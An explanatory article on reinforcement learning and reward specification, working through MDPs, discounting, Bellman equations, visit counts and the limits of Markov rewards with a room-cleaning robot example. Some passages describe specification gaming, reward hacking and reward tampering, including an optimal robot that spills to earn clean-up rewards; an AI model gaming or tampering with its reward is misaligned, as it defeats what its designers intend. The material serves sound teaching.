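# Reward maximisation in reinforcement learning and the problem of specifying what a system should do

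## Agent, environment, state, policy and reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions maximise a number called reward. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. Unlike in supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, the agent receives only a reward for what it did. After earning a reward of 3, it has to try something else to find out whether that would have earned 5. The reward may also come late, as when a chess player loses because of a mistake made thirty moves earlier. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat trial-and-error search and delayed reward as reinforcement learning's two most important distinguishing features.

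The framework grew out of two lines of work that were largely separate for decades. In the 1950s engineers and mathematicians studied optimal control, the problem of steering a system to minimise or maximise some measure of its behaviour over time. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a general method for such problems, and in 1957 introduced the formal model that reinforcement learning still uses. The other line came from psychology. Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" (1911) held that animals come to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort, and in 1948 Alan Turing described a design for a machine with a similar "pleasure-pain system". The two lines came together in the late 1980s, and Chris Watkins's work of 1989 is the usual landmark. Sutton and Barto had been working on the trial-and-error side since 1979, and their textbook fixed most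 of the vocabulary, though control theorists kept their own. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control theorists call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and that they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

### One cycle of interaction

Suppose a robot looks after a single room, which is either dirty or clean. When the room is dirty, the robot can clean it or leave the dirt. When it is clean, the robot can rest or spill something. The room starts dirty, and the outcome of each action is certain.

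Time runs in numbered steps. At step 0 the robot receives the state, S₀, which is the description of the situation on which the next step depends. Here the whole description is one word, "dirty". The robot picks an action, A₀, say cleaning up. The environment answers with a new state, S₁ (the room is now clean), and with a reward, R₁, which is always a single number however complicated the state may be. Then step 1 begins, the robot chooses between resting and spilling, and the cycle repeats. Written out in order, the record of a run looks like this:

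S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

Such a record is called a trajectory. Its steps can differ in duration, and its actions can be as small as applying a voltage to a motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. Both examples come from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter in which Sutton and Barto set out the formal model.

### The Markov decision process

That model, the Markov decision process or MDP, has six parts. There is a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, for every state and action. A starting distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor says how much a delayed reward counts. For the cleaning robot the states, actions and transitions fit in four rows:

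| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Clean up | Clean | 1 |
| Dirty | Leave the dirt | Dirty | 1 |
| Clean | Rest | Clean | 1 |
| Clean | Spill | Dirty | 1 |

The starting distribution assigns probability 1 to "dirty", and the discount factor is 0.9. These rows specify everything physical about the room, but only a reward function makes a clean room better than a dirty one.

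Most environments are less predictable. Sutton and Barto describe another two-state robot, which collects empty drinks cans and whose battery is either high or low. If it searches on a low battery, the battery may stay low or run flat, each with some probability. Each can earns a reward of +1, but if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The table for this robot is the same kind as before, except that it includes probabilities between 0 and 1.

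"Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to a condition on the state: the probabilities of what happens next must depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto suggest reading this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state must include whatever about the past still matters. If the cleaning robot had enough detergent for only three cleanings, "dirty" would no longer be a sufficient state, because the effect of cleaning would depend on how often the robot had cleaned before. The designer would have to add the detergent level to the state. The same problem arises in Go, whose rules forbid repeating a position, so the stones on the board do not determine which moves are legal. Murphy points out that the condition can always be met in principle by enlarging the state until it holds the entire history. In practice, a state that large may be unmanageable,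 and the agent often sees only part of the situation, as when a robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it. Partial observation calls for an extended model, the partially observable MDP.

The usual assumption is that reward is also Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest state and action. This assumption limits what a designer can specify.

An agent acts according to its policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The cleaning robot has two choices in each of two states, so it has four deterministic policies. Suppose the room starts dirty. Under one policy, the robot cleans up and then rests, so the room stays clean. Under another, it cleans up and then spills, so the room alternates between dirty and clean for ever. Under the other two, it leaves the dirt. These two policies differ only in what the robot would do in a clean room, which it never encounters,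 so their trajectories are identical.

### Return, discounting and value

To compare policies we need one number per run. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by the discount factor, written γ (gamma):

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and the eleventh by about 0.35. A robot that earned 1 on every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The mathematical reason for discounting is that without it, this robot and one that earned 2 on every step would both have infinite returns, so their returns would not show that the second did better. When every run is sure to end, as a game of chess is, each run is called an episode, and γ can be 1 because the return is finite without discounting.

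Discounting also makes an agent prefer to collect rewards sooner. Murphy gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that collects a single reward of 1 at the end of its task. Arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and arriving in 17 is worth 0.84. γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after any given step. On that reading, the cleaning robot would last about ten steps on average.

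The discount factor γ can change which behaviour counts as best. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises offers a choice between two loops: one gives a reward of 1 and then 0, the other 0 and then 2. At γ = 0.9 the second loop is better, worth 1.8 per trip against 1 for the first. At γ = 0.5 the two tie, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the first loop is better. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so whoever sets γ is specifying part of the task, whether or not they realise it.

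The return can vary from one run to the next because the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's actions may all be random. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards. A state may give a low reward on arrival and still have a high value because high rewards regularly follow it. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds under the given reward and environment.

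### Where the reward comes from

In practice, somebody decides what the reward will be, although the formal model treats it as coming from the environment. Murphy says explicitly that the method relies on the user to define the reward function.

The formalism places the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's control. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the circuit that computes its reward, even if that circuit is inside the robot's casing. The agent's knowledge does not affect where the boundary lies. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The formalism stipulates that the reward is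 beyond the agent's control, but the hardware may not guarantee this. A real reward is the output of a program on a computer, and an agent that could reach the program could interfere with it, which is called reward tampering.

The simplest source of reward is a formula that the designer writes down. Researchers have rewarded a robot learning to walk in proportion to its forward motion. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a robot arm that moves objects +1 for each object in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. A common choice for escaping from a maze is −1 on every step until the agent is out. A small change to the formula can change which behaviour it favours, even when the instruction sounds the same. If the designer of the maze instead gives +1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, every run that gets out has a return of exactly 1, so an agent that wanders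 for an hour before getting out does as well as one that walks straight to the exit.

Sometimes a rule already defines success and a program can apply it. Human Go players can dispute a score in rare cases, but *The Reward Problem* (2024) points out that computer Go relies on the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. AlphaGo's developers used these rules in training. Automatic checks like this have become a mainstay of language model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run tests on code the model has written, or check that a reply has the required format.

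No such check exists for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful letter of condolence. In these cases, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, and use its prediction as the reward. They can instead prompt an existing language model to act as judge, although Yang and colleagues warn that such judges are biased towards longer answers and affected by the order in which the candidates appear.

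Whichever of these sources the reward comes from, the designer still has to revise it. *The Reward Problem* quotes a 2007 remark by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya that "the designing process takes a lot of trial and error", and this is still a fair description. The designer tries a reward, looks at what the agent has learned, dislikes it, and changes the reward. The designer must therefore be judging the result by some standard other than the reward itself.

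The intended objective is what the designer actually wants, and formal papers usually model it as a "true reward". The proxy reward stands in for the intended objective during training. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Specification gaming means satisfying a stated criterion without achieving the intended result. The criterion doesn't have to be a training reward. For example, a program that passes an exam by looking up a stored answer key is gaming the specification even if exam marks were never its training reward. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the stated criterion is a reward.

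Sutton and Barto warn that a chess-playing agent rewarded for taking its opponent's pieces might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game. They recommend rewarding the agent only for winning. In their view, the reward should convey what the designer wants done and leave the agent to work out how to do it.

### The same parts in a language model

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and Yang and colleagues date its first use at scale to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022. The parts of the MDP carry over as follows:

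| Part of the MDP | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | The next token or, on a coarser view, a whole reply or tool call |
| Transition | The new token joins the end of the text |
| Policy | The model, which gives a probability for each possible next token |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the response ends, then a single score |
| Discount factor | Usually 1 |
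| Episode | One response, from its first token to an end marker or a length limit |

In one respect this is closer to the cleaning robot than to the can collector, because adding a given token to a text always has the same effect. While the model is only writing, the only randomness is in its own choice of tokens. That changes when the model receives responses from outside. A tool call, such as a web search or a command to run some code, is also a string of tokens, but its result depends on the search engine or the computer. In a conversation the user is part of the environment too, and Murphy counts the user's replies as one source of the environment's randomness.

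The framework does not specify how big an action should be. Sutton and Barto give the example of driving, where the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, or choices of where to go. For language models, the choice affects the mathematics. If each token is an action, a long answer is an episode of thousands of steps, with about 128,000 possible actions at each step for a model such as Llama 3. If the whole reply is the action, answering a single question is a one-step episode with no later reward to discount. When a model uses tools to work through a long job, treating each tool call as a step is often most natural.

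The Markov condition holds almost automatically because the state is the entire text, which includes its own history. It can fail when the text becomes too long for the model to process and the developers cut off the beginning or replace it with a summary.

The usual choice of γ = 1 also has a practical reason. When the only score comes at the end, any smaller value shrinks that score with every extra token. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer 1,000 tokens long would be worth about 0.00004 of its nominal reward when the model begins to write. A value much closer to 1 would mildly favour shorter answers, which Yang and colleagues describe as a largely unexplored way of controlling length. Developers who want shorter answers mostly add a length penalty to the reward instead.

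The reward does not normally appear in the text that the model reads. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters so that tokens that led to high rewards become more probable in similar contexts.

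## How an optimal policy is defined by the reward

An optimal policy is one that maximises value among all the policies available in an environment. The reward affects which policies are optimal only through their value. Changing the reward can make a different policy optimal, even if the environment stays the same.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in a dirty room, with γ = 0.9, and its designer is considering two rewards. Reward A gives 1 for each clean-up, and reward B gives 1 for each step that begins in a clean room. Either could seem a reasonable translation of the designer's goal, "keep the room clean".

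Under reward A, a robot that cleans up and then rests earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. A robot that alternates between cleaning up and spilling something earns 1 on every second step, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The best policy under reward A is therefore to keep making messes to clean up.

Under reward B, the resting robot earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The spilling robot is in a clean room only on every other step, so its return is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. A robot that leaves the dirt alone earns 0 under both rewards. With the same room, actions and discount factor, changing the reward from A to B makes resting much better than spilling, which was the best behaviour under A.

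### The Bellman optimality equation

Comparing policies one by one works for this robot, which has four deterministic policies. With two actions in each of 100 states there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Bellman's method avoids the enumeration by asking what the best possible return is from each state. Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve starting from state s. Then for every state:

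V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, so the sum is the average of the best achievable values of the possible next states. The factor γ discounts this average because those returns start one step later. The maximum selects the action that makes the bracketed expression largest. This expression is called the action value, Q\*(s, a), and is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally from then on.

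For the robot under reward A there are two such equations:

V\*(dirty) = max( 1 + 0.9 V\*(clean), 0.9 V\*(dirty) )

V\*(clean) = max( 0.9 V\*(clean), 0.9 V\*(dirty) )

The solution is V\*(dirty) ≈ 5.26 and V\*(clean) ≈ 4.74. In a clean room, resting has an action value of 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 4.26 and spilling has an action value of 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74, so the optimal action is to spill. Spilling earns no reward itself, so its advantage comes entirely from the higher value of the dirty room it leads to. Under reward B, the solution is 9 for a dirty room and 10 for a clean one, and the optimal action in a clean room is to rest (10) rather than spill (9.1).

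V\* appears on both sides of the equation, and value iteration is a simple way to solve for it. It starts from any guess, say 0 everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side, and takes the result as the next guess. Murphy notes that each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, sixty sweeps are enough to bring the robot's values within 0.01 of their true values. The best actions can become clear well before the values are exact. After one sweep under reward A, the guesses are 1 for a dirty room and 0 for a clean one, which already makes cleaning and spilling the better actions.

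A finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. With finitely many actions, at least one action in each state attains the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, and choosing one such action for every state gives a deterministic policy. That policy's value satisfies the equation with the maximum replaced by the chosen action. V\* also satisfies this modified equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the policy achieves V\* in every state.

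A policy cannot do better by choosing at random or by remembering what happened earlier. Randomising over actions gives a weighted average of their action values, which never exceeds the largest of them. For memory, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, take any policy that relies on history and pair it with one that starts fresh in the current state but acts as if that history had happened. By the Markov condition, both have the same expected future return, so having a history does not raise the return a policy can achieve from that state. Their theorem shows that one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

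The theorem depends on the agent being able to observe the state. Suppose the robot has two buttons and a broken dirt sensor. The left button cleans a dirty room and does nothing in a clean one. The right button makes a mess in a clean room and does nothing in a dirty one. If the robot also has no memory, its only deterministic policies are to always press left, which is worth 1 under reward A, or to always press right, which is worth 0. Choosing a button by coin toss at every step is worth 2.75.

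### Value as reward times visit counts

A different way of writing value makes the reward's role easier to see. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it, under the name occupancy measure, as

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

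The resting robot cleans up at step 0 and rests at every later step, so its discounted visit counts are 1 for cleaning up and 9 for resting. The spilling robot cleans up at even steps and spills at odd steps, so its counts are about 5.26 for cleaning up and 4.74 for spilling. In an endless task the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

To get from visit counts to value, multiply each count by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results:

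Value = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) x(s, a)

This is the expected return with its terms in a different order. The original definition adds up the reward step by step. The new one first groups all the occasions on which the robot takes the same action in the same state. This works only because the reward is Markov, so it is the same on each of those occasions.

| Behaviour from a dirty room | Clean up | Leave the dirt | Rest | Spill | Value under A | Value under B |
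|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up, then rest | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Clean up, then spill, repeatedly | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Leave the dirt | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four middle columns depend on the policy and the environment, not on the reward. Reward A puts a weight of 1 on the first of these columns, and Reward B puts the same weight on the third and fourth.

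Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, but not in the policy's probabilities. A robot that tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose between resting for ever and spilling for ever has a value of about 3.13 under reward A, halfway between 1 and 5.26. A robot that tosses a coin each time it is in a clean room has a value of about 3.79. Averaging the visit counts of two policies always gives the visit counts of some policy. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) shows how to recover that policy, which takes each action in a state with probability equal to the action's share of that state's visits. Averaging the resting and spilling rows gives 4.5 rests and 2.37 spills, so the recovered policy rests in a clean room about 66% of the time.

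Which visit counts are achievable? They cannot be negative, and they have to balance. Every visit to a state comes either from the starting distribution or from an action one step earlier that led there, and the extra step costs a factor of γ. For the robot the balance conditions are:

clean-ups + leavings = 1 + 0.9 × (leavings + spills)

rests + spills = 0.9 × (clean-ups + rests)

With four unknowns and two equations, the solutions form a plane, and because counts can't be negative, only a triangle of it is achievable. The triangle's corners are the three rows of the table. The four deterministic policies give only three corners because the two that leave the dirt have identical visit counts. In general, the achievable visit counts form a convex polytope, which generalises a polygon without dents to any number of dimensions. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves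 that the polytope's corners are exactly the visit counts of the deterministic policies.

So finding an optimal policy means maximising a linear function over a polytope, a region with flat sides. This is a linear programme, which mathematicians have known how to solve since the 1940s. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which is a second explanation of why some deterministic policy is optimal. If two corners tie for the maximum, every mixture of them is also optimal.

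Ties also show how a small change in the reward can produce a large change in the best behaviour. Suppose the designer can't decide between A and B and gives each a weight of one half. The resting and spilling robots then both have a value of 5. Spilling is optimal if A has 51% of the weight, and resting is optimal if B does. Changing the weights from the first case to the second moves the optimal policy from one corner of the triangle to another and raises the visit count for resting from 0 to 9.

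For realistic problems, the linear programme is usually too big to write down. Each feature added to the state multiplies the number of possible states, a problem commonly called the curse of dimensionality (Murphy). A room with fifty objects, each either in place or out of place, has about a million billion states.

### Which changes to a reward keep the ranking of policies

Many different reward functions rank policies in the same order. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every value by 10, so the order stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that multiplying by a positive constant does not change the optimal policies, whatever the environment's transitions are. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking.

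Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged when the task never ends. The visit counts of every policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the value of every policy rises by the same amount. If the designer adds 1 to every reward under A, the three values in the table become 11, 15.26 and 10. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) likewise states that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c and leaves the preferences between actions unchanged. The sign of a reward therefore has no meaning on its own in an endless task. For example, a robot that earns 0 in a clean room and −1 in a dirty one has the same optimal policies as one that earns 1 in a clean room and 0 in a dirty one.

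The rule can fail when episodes vary in length, because adding a constant to every reward changes the return more for policies that take longer. Suppose the earlier maze, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, has one route of 5 steps and another of 20. The returns are −5 and −20, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to every reward changes the returns to 5 and 20, so the long route becomes better, and staying in the maze forever is better still. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, also concludes that the agent would prefer to stay in the maze. Discounting does not fix this, since at γ = 0.9 the altered returns are about 4.1 for the short route and 8.8 for the long one.

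The constant changes the ranking because it isn't really being added everywhere. In the formal model, an episode ends in a terminal state, where the agent stays for ever and earns 0 per step. Adding 2 there as well would make the task endless, and with γ below 1 the original ranking would return. Similarly, with language models, adding 5 to the single score that each response receives doesn't change which responses are best, but adding even a small amount for every token rewards long answers.

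Changing the rewards can change which policy is optimal, even if the rewards stay in the same order. Suppose one policy earns one reward of 3 and another earns two rewards of 2, without discounting. The second policy is better, by 4 to 3. Squaring the rewards keeps their order, but makes the first policy better, by 9 to 8. A designer who decides only which outcomes are better, and not by how much, has therefore not fully specified what the system should do.

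Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment. Scaling does, as does potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel out along the way. Many other changes do too, including some that reorder the suboptimal policies. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 for each rest to reward A, repeated spilling is still optimal, with a value of 5.26, but the value of resting drops from 1 to −8, below that of leaving the dirt. Since learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the optimal ones.

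Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric test for whether two reward functions meet this stricter requirement. They treat each reward function as a vector and remove the part that adds the same amount to every policy's value. The two functions rank all policies identically exactly when the remaining vectors point in the same direction.

Two rewards can also agree on what is optimal in one environment and disagree in another. If the robot's designer tested it in a room where nothing could be spilled, cleaning up at once and then resting would be optimal under both A and B, so an optimal robot's behaviour there would not reveal which reward it had. The difference would appear only in a room with something to knock over. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the evidence determines a reward only up to its average over next states, then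 wherever the new environment's transitions differ, the expected reward could take any value.

### The role of the discount factor

The robot examples have all used γ = 0.9, but any other value between 0 and 1 would give the same optimal policies under rewards A and B. The choice of γ matters when an action reduces reward now and increases it later. Suppose each clean-up gives the robot a reward of −3 and each step that begins in a clean room gives a reward of 1. Cleaning up and then resting has a value of −3 + γ/(1 − γ), and leaving the dirt has a value of 0. Cleaning is worth 6 at γ = 0.9, but −2 at γ = 0.5, where leaving the dirt is optimal. The two options are equal at γ = 0.75. If γ is read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, a robot with γ = 0.75 runs for four steps on average. It spends one step cleaning up, for a reward of −3, and three in the clean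 room, for a total reward of 3.

Murphy uses a grid world to show what happens at the extremes of the discount factor γ. Three cells stand in a column, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom cell into the goal and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, moving down from the middle cell has an action value of 0.9, and moving up has a value of about 0.73 because the agent would have to come back. At γ = 0, both actions have a value of 0 because neither gives an immediate reward. At γ = 1, both have a value of 1, as in the undiscounted maze that gives a reward only at the exit.

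That last case is more awkward than an ordinary tie. An agent could move up from the middle cell and down from the top cell forever, choosing an action with the maximum value of 1 each time but earning nothing. This can't happen with γ below 1, because every detour reduces the discounted return. That is one reason the theorem about deterministic optimal policies assumes discounting.

### How learning algorithms look for good policies

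Value iteration and linear programming both need the transition probabilities. A learning agent usually doesn't have them, so it has to learn from experience, one transition at a time.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an estimate of Q\* for every action in every state. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. It then adjusts one entry of the table:

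Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the action's value, based on the reward received and the table's current value for the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate. If the robot starts under reward A with a table of zeros and α = 0.5, and it cleans up, the entry for cleaning rises from 0 to 0.5. Then it spills something. Spilling earns nothing, but it leads to a dirty room where the best entry is now 0.5, so the new estimate is 0.45 and the entry for spilling rises to 0.225. Over many repetitions, these updates pass credit for a reward back to the actions that made it possible.

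The robot has to try spilling before it can learn that spilling leads to reward. To explore, the agent commonly takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Murphy states that the table provably converges to Q\* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. When there are too many states for a table and a neural network replaces it, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the estimates may diverge.

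Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which in a language model are the weights of the network. The agent acts for a while, sees what return G followed each action, and updates:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is typically an average return. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than the baseline and less likely if it did worse. On average, the updates follow the slope of the value upwards. Without a baseline, adding a large constant to every reward could slow learning badly, even where it doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every action would look like a success.

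Following the gradient can lead to a poor policy. Suppose the robot that loses 3 for each clean-up and earns 1 per clean step begins training by spilling something half the time it is in a clean room. From a dirty start, it then loses 3 by cleaning up and earns only about 1.6 before the next spill, so the updates make clean-ups rarer. The robot then spends less time in clean rooms and has fewer chances to learn that resting there is worthwhile. Training can stall near the policy of leaving the dirt, which is worth 0, even though cleaning and resting would be worth 6. Sparse rewards cause a related problem. If nearly every action earns 0, as Murphy says of many tasks, the agent may rarely encounter anything to learn from.

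A trained policy need not be optimal. The reward determines which policies are best, but the result of training also depends on where the policy started, what the agent happened to try, what the network can represent and when the developers stopped. Whether the trained agent in any sense aims at reward is a separate question. A suboptimal policy may suit the designer better than an optimal one. For example, a robot trained on reward A that never happened to spill anything would learn to clean up and rest. Its policy would have a value of 1, compared with a maximum of 5.26, but the room would be clean. The reward would still be faulty, and more exploration could expose the fault.

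## Which goals a reward function can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. This implies that whenever a reward makes unwanted behaviour optimal, some other reward would make the wanted behaviour optimal. If the hypothesis is false, some goals have no correct reward, however many times the designer revises it.

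John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if both this definition and the reward hypothesis are accepted, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence. But the hypothesis doesn't define "goal", and whether it holds depends on how that word is defined.

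### A reward for any known policy

A reward function can always express the goal of following one particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives one that pays +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. The wanted policy earns the maximum on every step, so no other policy exceeds it. The cleaning robot would get +1 for cleaning a dirty room or resting in a clean one, and −1 for leaving the dirt or spilling. At γ = 0.9, cleaning up and then resting is worth 10, and repeated spilling is worth about 0.5.

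To write such a reward, the designer has to know the right action in every state. That is easy for a room with two states, but for chess it would mean knowing the best move in every position, which is what the agent was supposed to find out. The designer can reward winning without knowing those moves.

Skalse and Abate (2024) call this version of the question trivial in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Since training rarely finds an optimal policy, they also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. A reward for matching a known policy depends only on the number of mismatches, so a car that indicates late a hundred times could score worse than one that steers into oncoming traffic once.

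### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through a reward. The task can take three forms. Alice might have a set of acceptable policies, each of which should have a higher value than any policy outside the set. She might rank policies from excellent to dangerous, perhaps leaving out comparisons she doesn't care about. Or she might rank trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her express preferences such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get halfway in under twenty". For each form, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

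A reward function can't express a preference about what a system would do in situations that never arise. The two policies under which the cleaning robot leaves the dirt have the same visit counts, so they have the same value under every reward function. A designer who prefers the policy that would have rested in a clean room can't express that preference through reward, although starting some runs in a clean room would help.

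The other failure involves only behaviour that does occur. Suppose a warehouse robot has a day shift and a night shift, and can work or recharge in each. The designer wants it to work one shift and recharge during the other, and doesn't mind which is which. The state is "day" or "night", and the two alternate whatever the robot does. Of the four deterministic policies, the designer accepts two (work by day and recharge by night, or the reverse) and rejects two (always work, or always recharge).

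Because the robot's actions don't affect which state comes next, every policy has the same total visit count for "day", D, and the same total for "night", N. With γ = 0.9 and a daytime start, these are about 5.26 and 4.74. Value is linear in visit counts, so the wanted policies have these values:

V(work, recharge) = D × R(day, work) + N × R(night, recharge)

V(recharge, work) = D × R(day, recharge) + N × R(night, work)

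The unwanted policies have these:

V(work, work) = D × R(day, work) + N × R(night, work)

V(recharge, recharge) = D × R(day, recharge) + N × R(night, recharge)

The values of the two wanted policies have the same sum as the values of the two unwanted policies, because the same four terms appear in each pair. If both wanted policies were better than both unwanted ones, the wanted policies' sum would be larger, so no reward function can express the task. For example, a reward of 1 for working by day and 1 for recharging by night gives one wanted policy a value of 10 and the other a value of 0, while the unwanted policies get 5.26 and 4.74.

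The proof works for any discount factor, and Abel and colleagues state that changing the transitions wouldn't help either. This is because one can turn any policy into any optimal policy by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. In this example, changing one action in a wanted policy always produces an unwanted one, so at least one unwanted policy is as good as one of the wanted policies, whatever the transitions are. Abel and colleagues give a similar example from a grid world, where the task is to always move in the same direction, no matter which. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies the best.

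### Testing whether a task has a reward

Abel and colleagues also give a method for finding out whether any reward expresses a given task in a given environment. Once each policy's visit counts are known, "this policy beats that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Solving a linear programme then gives the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no reward does. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

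The method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But the input includes Alice's list of policies, which can be far too long to write out. The method also requires that rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward function can express a given ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that handles every case.

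Abel and colleagues tested how often no reward function can express a task. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states, three actions and randomly chosen transitions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. It was also lower when all the acceptable policies had to be exactly optimal instead of merely better than the rest. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived examples. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of ordinary goals are inexpressible, because a random set of policies is an unusual goal. People usually want a policy because of what it brings about, and policies that bring about similar things tend to be easy to group together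 with a reward.

One experiment tested a reward that the method had constructed. In a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move, the designer specified two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. A Q-learning agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policy did not match either of them quite so closely. The designer had to supply both policies in full before the method could find the reward.

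A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even if the designer wants the same policy in both. Suppose an agent starts each run in room 1 or room 2 at random, and the designer wants it to press the left button in room 1 and the right button in room 2. In one building, the left button keeps the agent in place and the right button moves it to the other room, so the desired policy always leads to room 1. In another building, the buttons do the opposite, so the same policy always leads to room 2. A reward for being in room 1 works only in the first building and a reward for being in room 2 works only in the second, so no reward that depends only on the room works in both.

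Abel and colleagues prove the result only for rewards that depend on the state alone, but suspect that it extends to others. In this example, rewarding the button presses would work in both buildings, but the designer would again be rewarding a policy they already know. When a single reward exists for a list of environments, their method finds it by combining the inequalities from all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can't write that list.

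### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues start from the designer's preferences over what happens, not over policies. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes can be random, the designer compares lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. One policy is better than another if the designer prefers the lottery it produces at every history length beyond some point. On this account, the designer can't prefer one of the two dirt-leaving policies to the other, because both produce the same history.

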